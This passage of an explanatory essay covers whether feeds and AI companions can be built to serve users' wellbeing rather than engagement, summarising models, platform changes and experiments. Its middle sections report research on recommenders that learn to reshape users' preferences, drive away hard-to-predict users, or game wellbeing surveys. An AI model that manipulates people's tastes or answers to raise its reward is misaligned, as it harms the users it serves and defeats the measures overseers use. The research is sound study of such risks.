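If the bans work, they will support the case for adaptation, though Cowen rejects the method. He told Haidt he was "totally against" a government stopping him from letting his 15-year-old use Twitter. Haidt is still not an optimist. He warned on a World Economic Forum podcast that children need to do hard things thousands of times, and that AI offers them a shortcut.

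### Company for people who have none

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a narrower case for AI companions. In 2024 he and three co-authors, including Inzlicht and Cameron, published *In praise of empathic AI*, a defence of chatbots that express empathy. The four had previously disagreed about the value of empathy. They ask whether people benefit from feeling heard, and leave aside whether a chatbot can feel anything. People tire of listening to others' troubles and favour their own group, but the co-authors found that ChatGPT did neither in informal tests.

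The authors list risks that a pessimist might raise. People used to a chatbot's tireless sympathy may find their friends' sympathy disappointing, which could deepen the isolation the chatbot was meant to relieve. They may lose the habit of comforting others, or a company may exploit their trust. The authors declared no competing interests, though one had support from a research alliance between the State University of New York and IBM. In *The Anti-Anti Approach*, Inzlicht (2024) later explained that the aim was less to promote AI than to answer criticisms he thought were mistaken.

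Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, distinguishes people who can act on their loneliness from people who can't. Loneliness, like hunger, usually pushes people to act, by ringing a friend or treating the friends they have better. Some old or cognitively impaired people can't find company whatever they do, so their loneliness is just suffering. Bloom would offer them AI companions. He expects many others to abstain or to ask their chatbot for less flattery, but he worries that the young may never learn to notice when they are boring someone.

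In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), he adds that chatbots should be compared with the human alternative. People also become depressed or delusional after talking to a therapist, a mother or a best friend, and he asks whether this happens more often with chatbots. His position would fail if AI companions mostly attracted people who could have made friends, and left them lonelier than similar people who didn't use them.

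Elon Musk, whose company xAI sells AI companions such as Ani, a character in its Grok chatbot, makes a much larger claim. According to The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, he has said that the companions will strengthen people's real-world connections and help to reverse population decline. "I predict — counter-intuitively — that it will increase the birth rate!" he wrote on X. Futurism reports that in the same post he said AI would "one-shot the human limbic system" (instantly overwhelm people's emotions), and that his only explanation for the prediction was "we're gonna program it that way".

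A companion could conceivably have this effect by helping a shy man practise conversation and then urging him to ask someone out. But to build such a companion, xAI would have to reward it for what happens after the user closes the app, and a man who found a partner might cancel his subscription. Researchers could test Musk's prediction by giving some single people access to a companion at random and counting, a few years later, how many in each group had partners or children. National birth rates would be a poor test because they also depend on housing costs, wages and much else.

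## Whether a system can be rewarded for long-term wellbeing

Engineers who want a feed to serve users' wellbeing can't observe that wellbeing directly, so they must infer it from clicks and time spent on the feed.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to explain how a platform can wrongly infer what users want from their behaviour. The model assumes that the platform is designed only to make its users happy, without regard to advertising revenue. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, which could cause the same harm under any business model.

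Their analogy is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host sees the nearly empty bowl and refills it, though the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right.

### One user, two minds

The model splits each user into an impulsive system, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective system, which thinks ahead. Only the reflective system's benefit counts as the user's utility. Four numbers describe a session:

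- v is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could do instead in the same time, such as sleeping or seeing a friend.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each item that the reflective system still wants another.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item grips the impulsive system, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to.

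At first the reflective system wants to stay, so the impulsive system makes no difference. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. Then the reflective system has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to grip the impulsive system. The chance of watching at least one unwanted item is p, of at least two p², and so on, which adds up to an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items. Each gives the user nothing and costs W. Putting the phases together:

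expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the reflective system keeps the user away altogether, and both quantities are zero.

In an invented example, a feed of bicycle-repair videos and a feed of prank clips each have a v of 3 and a W of 1.

| | Repair feed | Prank feed |
|---|---|---|
| Span (q) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
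| Moreishness (p) | 0 | 5/6 |
| Items the user wants | 10 | 5 |
| Items watched after wanting to stop | 0 | 5 |
| Session length | 10 | 10 |
| Utility | (2 × 10) − 0 = 20 | (2 × 5) − 5 = 5 |

The user spends the same amount of time on each feed, but the repair feed does her four times as much good. A platform that compares average session lengths will rate the feeds equally.

The spread of session lengths differs between these two feeds, but feeds with different utilities can also have the same spread, because span and moreishness affect session length in exactly the same way. A feed with q = 0.75 and p = 0.5, for example, has the same distribution of session lengths as one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.75, so recording more sessions wouldn't help tell them apart. Sessions average 5 items on both, but the utility is 7 for the first and 1 for the second.

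### How a well-meaning platform goes wrong

Suppose the platform keeps q at 0.8 and tries out ever more moreish clips:

| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 9 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 | 0 |

For a long time every change looks like a success, until users abruptly quit, or go "cold turkey", as Kleinberg and colleagues call it. They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero utility. The threat of users leaving does limit what a platform can do, as optimists argue, but in this model only once the feed is worth nothing to users.

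Greater moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping things are often enjoyable too. If v rose along with p in this example (v = 3 + p), utility would increase until p reached about 0.55, then fall, reaching zero at about 0.94. A platform that stopped increasing moreishness at the right point would do its users some good, but it couldn't tell from session length when to stop.

Removing temptation wouldn't make engagement a safe target either. A user who wants to fix a tap may need only one good video, but a platform can keep him longer with a series of mediocre ones. Without temptation (p = 0), a feed with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 gives sessions of 10 items and a utility of 5. A feed with v = 3 and q = 0.8 gives sessions of 5 items and a utility of 10. Maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. That may describe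 some specialised services, but it doesn't describe TikTok well.

### What would tell the feeds apart

The simplest remedy is to ask people how much they had meant to watch. Users of the repair feed wanted 10 items and watched 10, while users of the prank feed wanted 5 and watched 10. The excess over what people intended works better as a warning than as a target, because a platform could cut it to zero by driving all its users away.

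The number of users is also informative. In the example, people use the repair feed as long as their alternative is worth less than 3 per item, but they avoid the prank feed once their alternative is worth more than 1.5. Long sessions from a shrinking group of users therefore suggest a moreish product.

Platforms can also learn from how users respond to design changes. A pause screen gives the reflective system a chance to act, so someone who stopped enjoying the pranks ten minutes ago may leave, while someone who is enjoying the repair videos will carry on. If autoplay greatly lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip but barely affects science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences rest on the designer's assumptions about how a pause or autoplay affects people, which can't be checked from the log.

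The model proves that engagement can mislead a benevolent platform, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. It also assumes that users are unusually wise in knowing how likely they are to get stuck and in staying away when a visit isn't worth it.

### Worth and appeal

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) proposes a recommender based on each item's enrichment, which is its real worth to a particular user, and its temptation, which is its immediate pull on that user. Recommending whatever is most enriching doesn't work, because the user may not watch it. One of the three ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* when Netflix still posted DVDs, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

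People choose by a weighted average of enrichment and temptation, and they rate things afterwards by another weighted average. The method assumes that enrichment counts for more in the rating, since people think harder about it. In this invented example it has a weight of 0.25 when the user chooses and 0.75 when she rates:

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
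| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Quiz show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Clip compilation | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |
| Scrolling another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | not rated |

If the platform recommends the documentary, the user leaves to scroll the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the clips, she watches them and gets 2. The quiz show is the best recommendation because she will watch it and get 6. Adding the clips to the same screen would lower her enrichment to 2, so an extra option can make her worse off.

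Enrichment can be calculated from the two scores together, though neither measures it directly. With these weights, it equals (3 × rating score − choice score)/2, which for the clips is (11.25 − 7.25)/2 = 2. In practice the platform doesn't know the weights, so the method estimates them and the other unknowns by searching for the values that best reproduce people's past ratings and choices. The method also requires information about life outside the app. Anwar and colleagues assume that the pull of outside activities follows a bell curve, and that a brief survey can measure how enriching those activities are on average.

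If people rated as impulsively as they chose, the two scores would be identical and the method could not measure enrichment. This risk is serious for a thumbs-up button pressed mid-video, and smaller when people are asked about the video the next morning.

In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, the method beat rankings based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone and temptation alone. When the alternatives outside the app were worse than the app's own items, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept people away from those alternatives. The researchers also used real film ratings from MovieLens, but had to simulate the choices and assume that temptation didn't affect the ratings. Both tests therefore assumed that people behave as they do in the model. The method is better suited to YouTube or Netflix, where people pick a title, than to a feed where the next item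 appears automatically.

A recommender system can sometimes serve a user best by recommending nothing. If she would otherwise be revising for tomorrow's exam, even a documentary may do her harm. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) propose two rules for when an app that suggests places to go should make a suggestion. Under the first, it does so only if the probability that the outing will be worth the journey exceeds a threshold. Under the second, it does so only if the user isn't expected to lose much compared with her best alternative. They tested the rules on simulated travellers. A video app could apply similar rules at one in the morning if it could estimate what sleep was worth to the user.

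### Training the feed on purpose

Perhaps users could steer the recommender themselves by refusing items they would rather not see. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worth the effort. In this model, the user's reflective system decides whether to start an item, and their impulsive system decides how long to continue.

A woman might want calm music while she works but also love a singer who distracts her. While she is working, a calm song is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 8 (invented figures). The app plays the singer by default because most listeners like the singer and the songs keep people listening longer. If she accepts these songs, she gets 8 each time and the app never learns that she would prefer calm ones. If she refuses one, she gets nothing for that song, but the app infers what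 kind of listener she is and she gets 10 from then on.

The refusal pays off only if she looks far enough ahead:

horizon > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer)) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5 songs

Here r is how much a song is worth to her, and the horizon is roughly the number of future songs she takes into account. She would need a horizon of 20 if the singer's songs were worth 9.5, but only 1.25 if they were worth 2. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead will keep accepting the tempting songs, and the algorithm in effect trains her.

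The users who need the most foresight lose the least per song, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. But losing half a point on each of several thousand songs adds up to a substantial amount, and the user may never notice.

A button that takes a little effort to press can help by letting her show what she wants without refusing the singer every time. Suppose pressing it takes 1 unit of effort and the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm ones. The necessary horizon then falls from 5 to 3.5. The effort matters because anybody might send an effortless signal by accident.

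Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has full information about how every type of user behaves. A real user who skips a song can't be sure whether the app recorded it, or whether it counted the skip as a sign that she dislikes the singer or that she was in a hurry.

### Looking further ahead

Companies usually try to fix the problems of optimising for engagement by rewarding later behaviour. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) gives more weight to viewing that tends to bring members back or lead them to explore the catalogue, using these signals because true long-term measures are noisy and slow to arrive. Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) rewards longer sessions, return visits and new uses of the site, and penalises behaviour that predicts poor long-term outcomes. Both systems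 account for more than the next click, but they mostly reward further use of the same product.

In the two-minds model, counting returning users would still be an improvement. Users return only if the reflective system expects a visit to be worthwhile, so the platform would favour the repair feed. This is the optimists' argument about customers who leave, and it holds as long as the reflective system decides when to open the app.

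Habit undermines that condition. If a man opens the app out of habit while he waits for the kettle, his return is no more evidence of approval than the empty bowl of chips was. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habits out of their model, though they note that habits may contribute a good deal to overuse. They also point out that a clip from a friend can bring someone onto a platform who never decided to visit.

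Retention can also result from lock-in. People may return because their classmates' group chat or ten years of photographs are on the platform. Bursztyn's students would have paid for everyone to leave together, yet they would all have counted as retained users.

Retention can also rise because the rest of a person's life has got worse. If the user of the prank feed loses touch with friends and W falls from 1 to 0.5, the utility of a visit rises from 5 to 10, which gives her more reason to come back. But an evening of 30 items, 10 on the feed and 20 on other things, falls in value from 15 + 20 = 35 to 15 + 10 = 25. If the feed had helped to displace her friends, its retention figures would have improved as a result.

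Denton and colleagues draw a similar lesson for chatbots from the history of feeds. Platforms moved from optimising for clicks to optimising for "long-term value", but mostly defined that value as retention or sustained engagement. Pursuing these goals can leave problems such as addiction and weaker relationships untouched or make them worse. A chatbot company could repeat the mistake if it replaced instant ratings with subscription renewals.

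### When it pays to change the user

A longer horizon also brings back Russell's worry that a system may change its users to make them more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender could also improve its accuracy by driving away people who are hard to predict. They call either incentive hidden when it exists but doesn't affect what the system learns, for instance because training never links an action to its later consequences.

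"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" shows how easily a change in training can reveal a program's incentive to alter the data it will see next. In one test, a program has to predict two numbers that both average zero. The right answer is always zero, but a wrong guess about one number makes the other easier to predict next time. With ordinary training, the program learned the right answer. With an added outer loop, which ran several copies of the program and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, it often learned to make the wrong guess, although the scoring had not changed. In a simulated news service, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

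A company that keeps whichever version of its feed raises retention is running something like this outer loop by hand, and could end up selecting the version that changed its users in the most profitable way. Real tests involve far fewer versions and rounds than a simulation, so the selection pressure is probably much weaker.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each program between groups of users, so that it couldn't benefit from its earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

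A Berkeley study that pessimists cite in support of Russell measured the problem directly in simulated users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained one recommender for long-term engagement and another only for the next choice. Both pushed users' tastes toward a single point, but the long-term one did so more strongly, so here too shortening the horizon reduces the problem without removing it. A standard engagement measure would not detect the shift, because a system could completely rewrite a user's tastes and still score highly, provided she stayed engaged.

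The study's remedy is to predict how a new recommender would change people before anyone launches it. A model trained on past behaviour estimates the tastes a user would develop under the new system and those she would have developed if she had seen random items, which the study treats as her natural development. The measure is how much she would have liked the new system's recommendations if she had developed those natural tastes. The recommender is penalised for showing her items that she loves but would otherwise have found dull. On this measure, the long-term system scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a system trained with the penalty.

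The penalty is crude. It might apply to a feed that slowly taught someone to love opera, since random items would probably never have done so. Carroll and colleagues accept this as a drawback of being cautious. They also say that nobody has yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

Field evidence so far concerns a milder effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a platform temporarily changed what people saw. Their responses gave the recommender new information, and it seems to have kept recommending differently afterwards. That could help users, since a recommender that has only shown someone pranks has no data on whether she would like bicycle repair. The experiment measured engagement, so it doesn't show whether anyone was better off.

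### Rewarding wellbeing itself

A company could skip these substitutes and reward the system based on what people say about their own lives. The most immediate obstacle is that few people answer surveys. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 700 of an app's 1,000 users rate their month at 8 out of 10 and the other 300 rate it at 3. The average is 6.5. If half of the unhappy users quit before the next survey, the average rises to 7.1, though nobody has become happier.

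Part of the reply is to survey random samples of users, including people who have left, and use their answers to interpret the clicks. If changes that raise engagement also tend to raise satisfaction, engineers can rely on their plentiful behavioural data, but if the two move in opposite directions, they should give engagement less weight. Satisfaction that rises with session length and then falls would suggest that the content is valuable but hard to stop consuming. A few thousand honest answers could settle questions like these, but not which of two videos a feed should show a particular person.

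Wellbeing also changes slowly and for many reasons. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who at first became more productive working with AI, while their expertise gradually eroded. Diary studies and panels that follow people for months can detect such effects, but they are hard to run on a large scale, and their results usually arrive after the company has built the model.

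Large platforms have an advantage here because they can run huge randomised experiments. Suppose a new ranking raises life satisfaction by 0.02 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual spread of a measure across people). By the usual formula, an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. Facebook could find them easily. But after a year it would have a result for only one ranking, and engineers adjust rankings all the time.

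A company could look for early signs that predict wellbeing a year later, such as repeated failed attempts to close the app, and reward the system for reducing them. Netflix already uses early signs to predict who will return. But a sign may stop predicting wellbeing once the system is rewarded for changing it, much as a school can raise exam marks without teaching more. The company would have to repeat the long experiment from time to time to check that the sign still predicts wellbeing.

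That danger grows when the system can influence the survey answers directly. A feed rewarded for the results of a monthly survey might learn to show people photographs of their grandchildren the day before. A chatbot might persuade its user that her life is going well, or lower her expectations until she is satisfied with it. Krueger and colleagues warn that, for any system trained on human feedback, changing what people want may be easier than providing it.

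Companies can guard against this by keeping some measures out of training and having outsiders collect them. Even then, a company that keeps submitting new versions until one passes will turn the check into another target. If a useless version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is 64%. Testing the successful version again on new people brings its risk of passing by luck back to 5%, but takes another year.

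Better data can't settle whose standard of wellbeing a recommender should use. In the two-minds model, the reflective system's judgment is correct by definition. But some people's reflective judgments are too harsh. A workaholic may regret every evening off, for example, even though her impulsive system may be a better guide to what she needs. Ideas of a good life also differ between cultures, and what benefits one person may leave others worse off. Denton and colleagues therefore want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values.

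Optimists can answer that ranking by clicks also imposes a standard, one that few users would choose if asked. Anwar and colleagues leave the meaning of enrichment open, so a platform could let each user define it. A company could also set the more modest goal of showing people less of what they say they didn't want, which requires no theory of the good life. This works well for an adult who has the feed to herself, but less well when a 14-year-old and her parents have all thought about it and still disagree, for example if she wants her videos until midnight and they want them to stop at nine.

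## What happened when platforms and researchers changed what feeds optimise

Platforms have repeatedly changed what their feeds optimise without first deciding whose idea of wellbeing should count. Outside researchers have begun using browser extensions to re-rank people's real feeds, so they can test rankings that no platform has agreed to try.

### YouTube and Facebook change their targets

YouTube at first promoted the videos people clicked on, which favoured misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time, so a video gained little from a click if the viewer left after ten seconds. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, recalled in a 2021 post on the company's blog that views immediately fell 20%. YouTube kept the change because it thought watching was a better sign of value than clicking. Later it began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to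 five stars. It counted watch time as "valued" only if the viewer gave the video four or five stars, and trained a model to predict how everyone else would rate what they watched.

The surveys brought the feed closer to what viewers thought of each video afterwards, but they didn't measure whether viewers regretted how long they had spent watching. Someone can give five stars to each of ten videos and still wish she had gone to bed after the third.

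In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversations among friends and family, over videos and articles that people watched or read passively. He expected people to spend less time on the site. At the end of the month he told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each daily user. Facebook accepted this loss when it thought the change would serve its business in the long run.

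Facebook couldn't observe whether an interaction was meaningful, so it counted comments, reactions and reshares instead. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, that the formula gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. A family argument about immigration can easily produce more long comments than a baby photo. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and politicians were making angrier posts to suit the formula. One Polish party estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%.

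In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before, according to internal notes obtained by The Washington Post. Outsiders can't check the methods because the notes aren't published studies.

### What users say they would rather see

Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preferences at Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They asked each participant about the tweets that the platform's ranking had selected for them and the tweets that a newest-first feed would have shown. The ranked feed contained more angry tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side. Readers slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they did not prefer the ranked political tweets, and those tweets left them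 feeling worse about their political opponents.

The team then re-sorted the collected tweets by what readers said they wanted. The top tweets expressed less anger and hostility, but the new order might also have shown people more tweets from their own political side. A feed that follows stated preferences may therefore be more pleasant without being better for political life. Nobody used the re-sorted feed day to day, so we don't know whether people would have spent less time on it.

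In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied the same gap among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources, and they blamed the ranking for this. The researchers then asked each participant to build a news feed for an invented person. These feeds drew on more reliable sources than a comparison feed designed to maximise engagement, and participants found them more satisfying.

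The participants weighed accuracy against how entertaining a post was and whether it suited the person they had in mind. That makes the study a useful source of ideas about what to ask users. But it can't show how common the gap is, because it had only 20 participants and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't show one. People may also be more high-minded when they choose for somebody else, and may like a feed partly because they built it.

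If users do want something other than what they click on, a platform needs a way to turn their wishes into a ranking. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built one from a psychological theory that sorts human motives into 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and power. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 for each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. If a user sets caring to 1, power to −1 and the rest to 0, a post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for power gets 3 points.

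In the first of two experiments, 141 people looked at two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They picked out the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, against 50% for guessing. Participants always recognised a feed ranked by concern for nature, but did no better than chance with one ranked by the wish to avoid upsetting people.

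In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Recognition declined as they adjusted more values at once, then levelled off. The order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's, with an average correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If one post ranked above another in X's feed, it had only about a 53% chance of ranking above it in the user's own.

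The sliders therefore change the feed in ways that users can see, which some platforms' controls do not. The experiments tested whether people could recognise the feed, but not whether they would keep using it or feel better for it. For example, a user who turns up "achievement" to hear her colleagues' good news may end up envying them.

### Five rankings on three platforms

To measure effects on people's lives, researchers have to change the feeds people use and keep the change in place for months. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included an American presidential election.

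Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened one of the three sites on a computer, the extension intercepted the first few dozen posts, sent their text to the researchers' server, and displayed what the server returned. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back in their original order, so a slower page couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

The sample was 9,386 American adults who kept the extension for at least a week. The team screened more than 250,000 people to find them and spent over $400,000 on recruitment.

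The researchers assigned people at random to the control group or to one of five rankings:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed reasoning, compassion, curiosity, respect, shared interests or a personal story.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, and also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
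- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of what the person saw.

The last three won a competition judged by academics. The organisers chose the first two. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped to pay for those two, and they used its classifiers (programs that rate a text for qualities such as compassion).

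The second ranking used a simple formula:

score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

Here "manipulation" covers fearmongering, stereotyping and outrage. In an invented example, an angry but well-argued post scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for manipulation and 0.4 for toxicity, while a mild post scores 0.3, 0 and 0. The first ranking uses only the bridging score, so it puts the angry post on top. The second also subtracts half of the manipulation and toxicity scores, so the angry post gets 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0 and ranks below the mild post, which gets 0.3. In practice, each ranking moved a post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

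Before the experiment, the team dropped a planned reward for nuance because its nuance classifier mostly picked out long comments. Keeping the reward would have meant partly testing whether long comments reduce political hostility. The team also dropped a penalty for profanity, which kept catching constructive posts.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The table shows how each ranking affected polarisation and people's experiences online, both in standard deviations, and daily use, in minutes. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

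| Ranking | Polarisation | Good experiences | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

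Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Participants rated their own party about 40 points warmer than the other on a 100-point scale, and the rankings narrowed that gap by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this to undoing two and a half years of the average rise in American polarisation.

The result is fragile. The 1.5-point change isn't statistically significant at the 5% level by itself, although the change in the broader index that includes it is. The researchers also named ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one reaching significance by luck. But four of the five rankings were meant to reduce polarisation, and all five moved it in the same direction, which makes luck a less likely explanation. An earlier ten-day experiment on X, by Tiziano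 Piccardi and colleagues, found a similar drop of 2.1 points.

The more important result for the dispute over wellbeing is that the rankings had no detectable effect on it. Participants reported how often in the past two weeks they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The rankings changed their answers by −0.003 standard deviations, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.04. A large benefit or harm is therefore unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a change of 0.02, which would matter across a billion users.

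The null result counts against the hope that a less hostile feed will make people noticeably happier as a side effect. But it doesn't show that ranking has no effect on wellbeing, because none of the rankings aimed to improve mood or sleep, and the extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

People's experiences on the platforms got slightly worse. The survey asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been upset, or seen something bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings caused most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is upsetting, that people dislike posts that contradict their assumptions, and that posts from strangers may have displaced ones that users valued. Add News was among the rankings that most reduced polarisation, but also among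 those that most worsened people's experiences. It did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues present these as the effects of all five rankings together, but the figures are almost identical to those they report separately for the two bridging rankings, and they don't explain why. A plain average of the five rows in the table would give a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X, because Diverse Approval had a large effect in the opposite direction. The averages for Facebook and Reddit would still show falls, of 0.29 and 0.12 minutes.

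The rise on X is evidence against the assumption that a platform's own ranking already maximises the time people spend on it. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could do better for society without losing engagement. However, X may have cared less about time spent on computers than about phone use, subscriptions or what its owner wanted people to see.

### A reminder to go to sleep

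In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities told viewers, in friendly clips mostly under 30 seconds long, that it was late and they should sleep. The campaign was partly public relations, but the platform ran it as a randomised experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* analyses that experiment.

For eight days, the platform added a small bonus to the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus made a clip more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it, and ended for each user once one had appeared. The average user received about 400 videos a day, so the platform changed at most one of them.

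The researchers compared 100,000 people from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group, and overall use was 2.18% higher. Average use was 1.8 hours a day, so the overall increase averaged more than two minutes a day across the whole treatment group, most of whom never received a reminder.

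If the whole difference came from the people who received a clip because of the bonus, their late-night use nearly doubled. The effect also outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Because of the randomisation, we can be confident that the campaign caused the increase. Two checks support this. The groups didn't differ among people who never opened the app at night, or in time spent on live broadcasts, which the bonus didn't affect.

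The researchers argue that, before the campaign, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. On their account, when users watched the reminders, the system got new information about their tastes and kept using it after the bonus had ended.

The contents of people's feeds offer some support. During and after the campaign, games, anime and sports made up a slightly larger share of the treatment group's recommendations, and books, cars and farming a slightly smaller one. Categories already popular with viewers of celebrity videos tended to gain the most. Users also became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, including those unrelated to celebrities. The researchers take this as a sign of better matching, since an advertising effect should have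 favoured celebrity videos and related categories.

But the researchers couldn't look inside the recommender, so they could only infer that it had learned. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity videos in people's recommendations rose by only 0.6% relative to its previous level, while the share of games rose by 3.9%. If the system had discovered a hidden demand for celebrities, their share would probably have risen more.

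A simpler explanation may be that clips of a likeable star at three in the morning kept people on their phones a little longer, and some of them got used to staying up. If people watch more games and anime at that hour, their feeds would have shifted in the same direction without the system learning anything about celebrities. The researchers reply that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix, but concede that the clips might have made people fonder of the platform as a whole. They also predicted larger effects among users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, but the differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance.

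The platform could settle the question by repeating the campaign and excluding half of the treated users from the recommender's training on responses to the clips. If both halves stayed up equally late in the following weeks, the learning explanation would be wrong.

Whichever explanation is right, the platform kept rewarding its feed for viewing. It added a message about sleep, and measured viewing went up. Nobody asked the users how they slept or whether they enjoyed the extra videos.

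### What became of the Sora feed

When OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025, it said that it would not optimise the feed for time spent, and would favour videos likely to inspire people to make their own. Users could steer the feed in plain words, and OpenAI planned to ask them regularly about their wellbeing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better for having used Sora. If they didn't, he said, OpenAI would make significant changes, and would withdraw the app if it couldn't fix the problem.

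This was an unusually demanding standard for a company to set itself in public, close to the "regret test" that some engineers favour. OpenAI has since closed the app, but we can't infer from that whether Sora met the standard. A company might close such an app because users regretted the time they spent on it, because too few people used it, or because the videos cost too much to generate. Only the survey answers could show whether people thought their lives had improved.

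Pinterest's 2026 system, described earlier, is closer to what companies usually mean by the long term. A user could score well on everything it rewards and still wish she visited less. Pinterest has less reason to worry about the cost of its promise than OpenAI had, because the system is meant to pay for itself.

### The price of a different feed

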